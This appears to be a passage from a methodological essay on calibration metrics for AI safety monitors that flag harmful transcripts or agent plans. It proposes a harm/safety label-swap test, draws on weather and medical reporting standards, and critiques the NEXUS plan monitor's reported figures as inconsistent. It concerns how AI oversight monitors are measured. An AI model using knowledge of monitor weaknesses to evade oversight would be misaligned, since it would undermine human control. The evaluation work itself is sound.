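1. Replace every probability of harm *p* with 1 − *p*, and exchange the outcomes 1 and 0.
2. Keep each case in the group it was in before, and replace each threshold *t* with 1 − *t*.
3. Run the same code again and compare the two sets of results.

| What should happen | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Stay the same | Event ECE, confidence ECE, Brier score and its three parts, logarithmic score, skill against the base rate, calibration slope, accuracy, ROC area, Peirce, Heidke and Matthews scores |
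| Change sign | The gap in each group, signed bias, calibration intercept |
| Become one minus the old value | Base rate, average forecast, and the forecast and frequency in each group |
| Trade places | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
| May differ | Precision, recall, F1, critical success index, precision-recall area, observed-to-expected ratio, net benefit, and any cost-weighted score whose weights the analyst left alone |

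The calibration slope and intercept are common in medicine. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain how to compute them. The analyst fits a logistic curve to the outcomes, using only the log-odds of the forecast as input:

$$\text{log-odds of harm} = a + b \times \text{log-odds of the forecast}.$$

The slope is *b*, and a value below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. The intercept is the value of *a* when the analyst fixes *b* at 1, and a negative value means the forecasts are too high on average. Swapping the event reverses the sign of both log-odds, so *b* stays the same and *a* changes sign. In the example, the slope is 0.69 under both codings, while the intercept is −0.11 when harm is the event and +0.11 when safety is. A reader can use the two numbers to separate the two meanings of "overconfident"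 described earlier.

Different failures of the test suggest different mistakes. If the Brier score changes, the code has probably reversed only the outcomes or only the forecasts. If the Brier score stays the same but event ECE changes, the code has probably rebuilt the bins. If F1 stays the same on a set where harm is rare, the code may have ignored the new labels or averaged F1 over both classes.

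The swap test can't find a mismatch that was already in the data. If a file pairs probabilities of harm with a record of safety, the swap reverses both columns and leaves the Brier score unchanged. A better check for this is to read the ten transcripts with the highest predicted probabilities of harm, which should look harmful.

### What can a reader recover from an incomplete report?

If a reliability table treats safety as the event, a reader can convert it to harm by subtracting each forecast and frequency from one, but rounding may have removed important information. A safety forecast printed as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, so the forecast probability of harm could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold range.

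Precision and recall, together with the base rate and the size of the test set, give the full table of verdicts:

$$\text{hits} = \text{recall} \times \text{harmful cases}, \qquad \text{flagged} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{precision}}.$$

For the example monitor, a recall of 0.292 on 480 harmful transcripts means 140 hits, and a precision of 0.70 means 200 flags. So there were 60 false alarms and 340 misses. From these counts, a reader can work out that 70% of the flagged transcripts and 3.5% of the 9,800 passed transcripts were harmful. Checking calibration also requires the average forecast for each verdict, which can't be calculated from precision and recall.

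A report needs to state the base rate, because precision and recall alone don't determine what share of safe transcripts the monitor flags. With this precision and recall, the monitor flags 0.6% of safe transcripts at a base rate of 4.8%, but would flag 12.5% of them at a base rate of 50%.

Rounding again hides more under safe coding. To two decimals, the monitor's precision for safety is 0.97 and its recall for safety is 0.99. Even a reader who knows the base rate and the size of the set can only narrow the number of hits to between about 137 and 239, which puts recall for harm between 28% and 50%. A report that uses safe coding should give more decimals or, better, the four counts.

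Confidence ECE alone doesn't show the direction of the error. Suppose a monitor labels every transcript safe with a confidence of 0.95 and has a confidence ECE of 0.05. Either no transcripts were harmful and the monitor overestimated the rate of harm by five percentage points, or 10% were harmful and it underestimated the rate by five points. Accuracy would distinguish the two cases here because all the verdicts are the same. If a monitor gives both safe and unsafe verdicts, the reader needs the accuracy and average confidence for each type of verdict.

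### Guidance from weather and medicine

Weather services have long published the counts that a swap test needs. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* (2007) covers seasonal forecasts of whether, for example, temperatures will be below, near or above normal. Forecasting centres supply the number of hits and false alarms for each of the three categories and each probability bin. National services can add up the counts for their own region and compute the scores they need. The centres also publish reliability diagrams with histograms of how often they issued each probability.

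The document calls error bars "essential" because there are so few seasonal forecasts to check. The same reasoning applies to a monitor whose test set contains few harmful cases. The document also tells centres not to mix results from different seasons. *Forecast verification* explains that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and bias the result towards the most common conditions. For a monitor, the equivalent would be to report ordinary traffic and deliberate attacks separately.

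Weather services also name their events precisely. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide for users of its seasonal forecasts, gives the example of European spring temperatures falling in the upper third of their usual range. For a safety monitor, "harmful under version 3 of the deployer's policy" would be comparably precise.

TRIPOD+AI is the main reporting checklist for prediction models in medicine. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*) developed it through two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. Several of its 27 items apply directly to monitors. Authors should define the outcome, describe the people who judged it if the judgment was subjective, and explain how they calculated the predictions. They should give the number of participants with and without the outcome, and confidence intervals for performance.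 They should also report any methods they used to deal with unequal classes and any recalibration that followed.

In the glossary of their checklist, Collins and colleagues say that calibration is "best assessed graphically", with a smoothed curve of observed against estimated values. But the checklist is a guide to reporting and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. Under its item on performance measures, authors should name the measures they used and give their reasons. A study could satisfy that item with confidence ECE as its only calibration measure, and readers could still be unable to tell the direction of the error.

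In a 2024 overview, Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and recommended a core set of four: the area under the ROC curve, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as *net benefit*, and a plot of the forecasts for people with and without the event. They prefer the calibration plot to summary measures of calibration because a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others.

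F1 was the only one of the 32 measures to fail both of their criteria, that a measure should be proper and that it should either leave out the costs of errors or handle them correctly. They also object that F1 changes when someone switches the labels. The change can be modest when the classes are balanced, as in their own example. The ADNEX model estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, its F1 was 0.82 for malignant tumours, and the published counts give 0.76 for benign ones.

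They then recalibrated ADNEX, which had underestimated the risk. The calibration plot moved closer to the diagonal, and every strictly proper score improved. But accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse, so a developer who judged the recalibration by F1 would have rejected it.

Net benefit is the share of cases that are hits minus a penalty for false alarms, which is their share of cases multiplied by the odds of the threshold. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, those odds are 0.1, and the example monitor blocks the top two groups, which gives 300 hits and 700 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.023, compared with zero for passing everything. Under safe coding, the monitor's net benefit is 0.702, compared with 0.472 for passing everything. The monitor's advantage grows from 0.023 to 0.230 because the unit is now one harmless transcript passed, which is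 worth a tenth of one harmful transcript stopped. The monitor has the higher net benefit under both codings, but net benefits from different reports are comparable only if the reports use the same event.

Neither field's guidance includes a swap test. Neither covers monitors that answer differently when asked about the opposite event, although the TRIPOD+AI item on how predictions were calculated comes close.

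### NEXUS against the list

In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent uses any tools. It combines fixed rules, a scan of the inputs to each tool, and a risk score from a logistic regression on nine features of the plan. It then allows the plan, blocks it, prompts the user to confirm it, or sends it back for revision. The monitor uses the risk score mainly to choose between blocking a plan and prompting for confirmation when the plan breaks exactly one critical rule.

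| Convention | What the paper gives |
|---|---|
| Event | "Unsafe", under harm coding |
| Readout | The nine features and the recalibration method (Platt scaling) |
| Test set | 103 unsafe and 25 safe plans, a base rate of 80% |
| Base rate expected in use | Missing |
| Plot | Probability of "unsafe", with marker size showing the number of cases |
| Binning | 15 bins of equal width |
| Scores after recalibration | ECE 0.013, Brier score 0.041 |
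| Signed bias and Brier decomposition | Missing |

This is better than many of the guard-model papers discussed earlier, because the plot is unfolded and shows the direction of each error. But the event needs a fuller description. Of the 103 "unsafe" test plans, 24 are ambiguous requests where the right response is to ask for confirmation or a revision. "Unsafe" therefore means the plan should not run as proposed, which is broader than "harmful".

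The test set is also small. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some bins hold few plans, so they treat the diagram as a "qualitative diagnostic" and rely on ECE and the Brier score instead. But ECE comes from the same thinly filled bins. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor with a Brier score of 0.041 would, on average, have an event ECE of at least 0.014 on 128 cases through chance alone. The difference between Platt scaling, at 0.013, and isotonic regression, at 0.012, therefore means nothing. (The paper calls Platt scaling the lowest of the two.)

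The missing base rate matters for anyone who wants to use the monitor. NEXUS caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans and stopped one of the 25 safe ones, so 99% of its interventions were right. If 1% of real plans were unsafe, that share would fall to about 19%. The 19% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%, because the false-alarm rate is estimated from only 25 safe plans.

The published calibration figures also conflict with another result. When Hossain and colleagues used the recalibrated score alone, it flagged 39 unsafe plans and no safe ones, so the other 64 unsafe plans and all 25 safe plans must have scored below the threshold. The paper gives this threshold as 0.70 in one place and 0.75 in another, so the calculation below uses the more lenient value.

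If the ECE of 0.013 is an event ECE, as the diagram's axis suggests, the average forecast must be within about 0.013 of the base rate of 0.805. Even if all 39 flagged plans scored 1, the other 89 would need to average about 0.70. The missed unsafe plans can't have scored above 0.75, so the safe plans would have to average at least 0.57. The safe plans would then add at least 8.1 to the sum of squared errors, and the missed unsafe plans at least 4.0. Dividing the total by 128 gives a Brier score of at least 0.09, more than twice the reported 0.041.

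So the figures can't all describe the same scores, event and cases. Swapping harm for safety as the event would leave both ECE and the Brier score unchanged, so it can't explain the conflict. The calibration figures may come from another version of the scorer, or from a narrower event such as "should be blocked". The paper also lists 300 training, 63 validation and 128 test plans, but the benchmark contains only 428, so some plans must belong to more than one set. Hossain and colleagues have released the plans and the trained scorer, so a reader can check the figures by rerunning the calibration.
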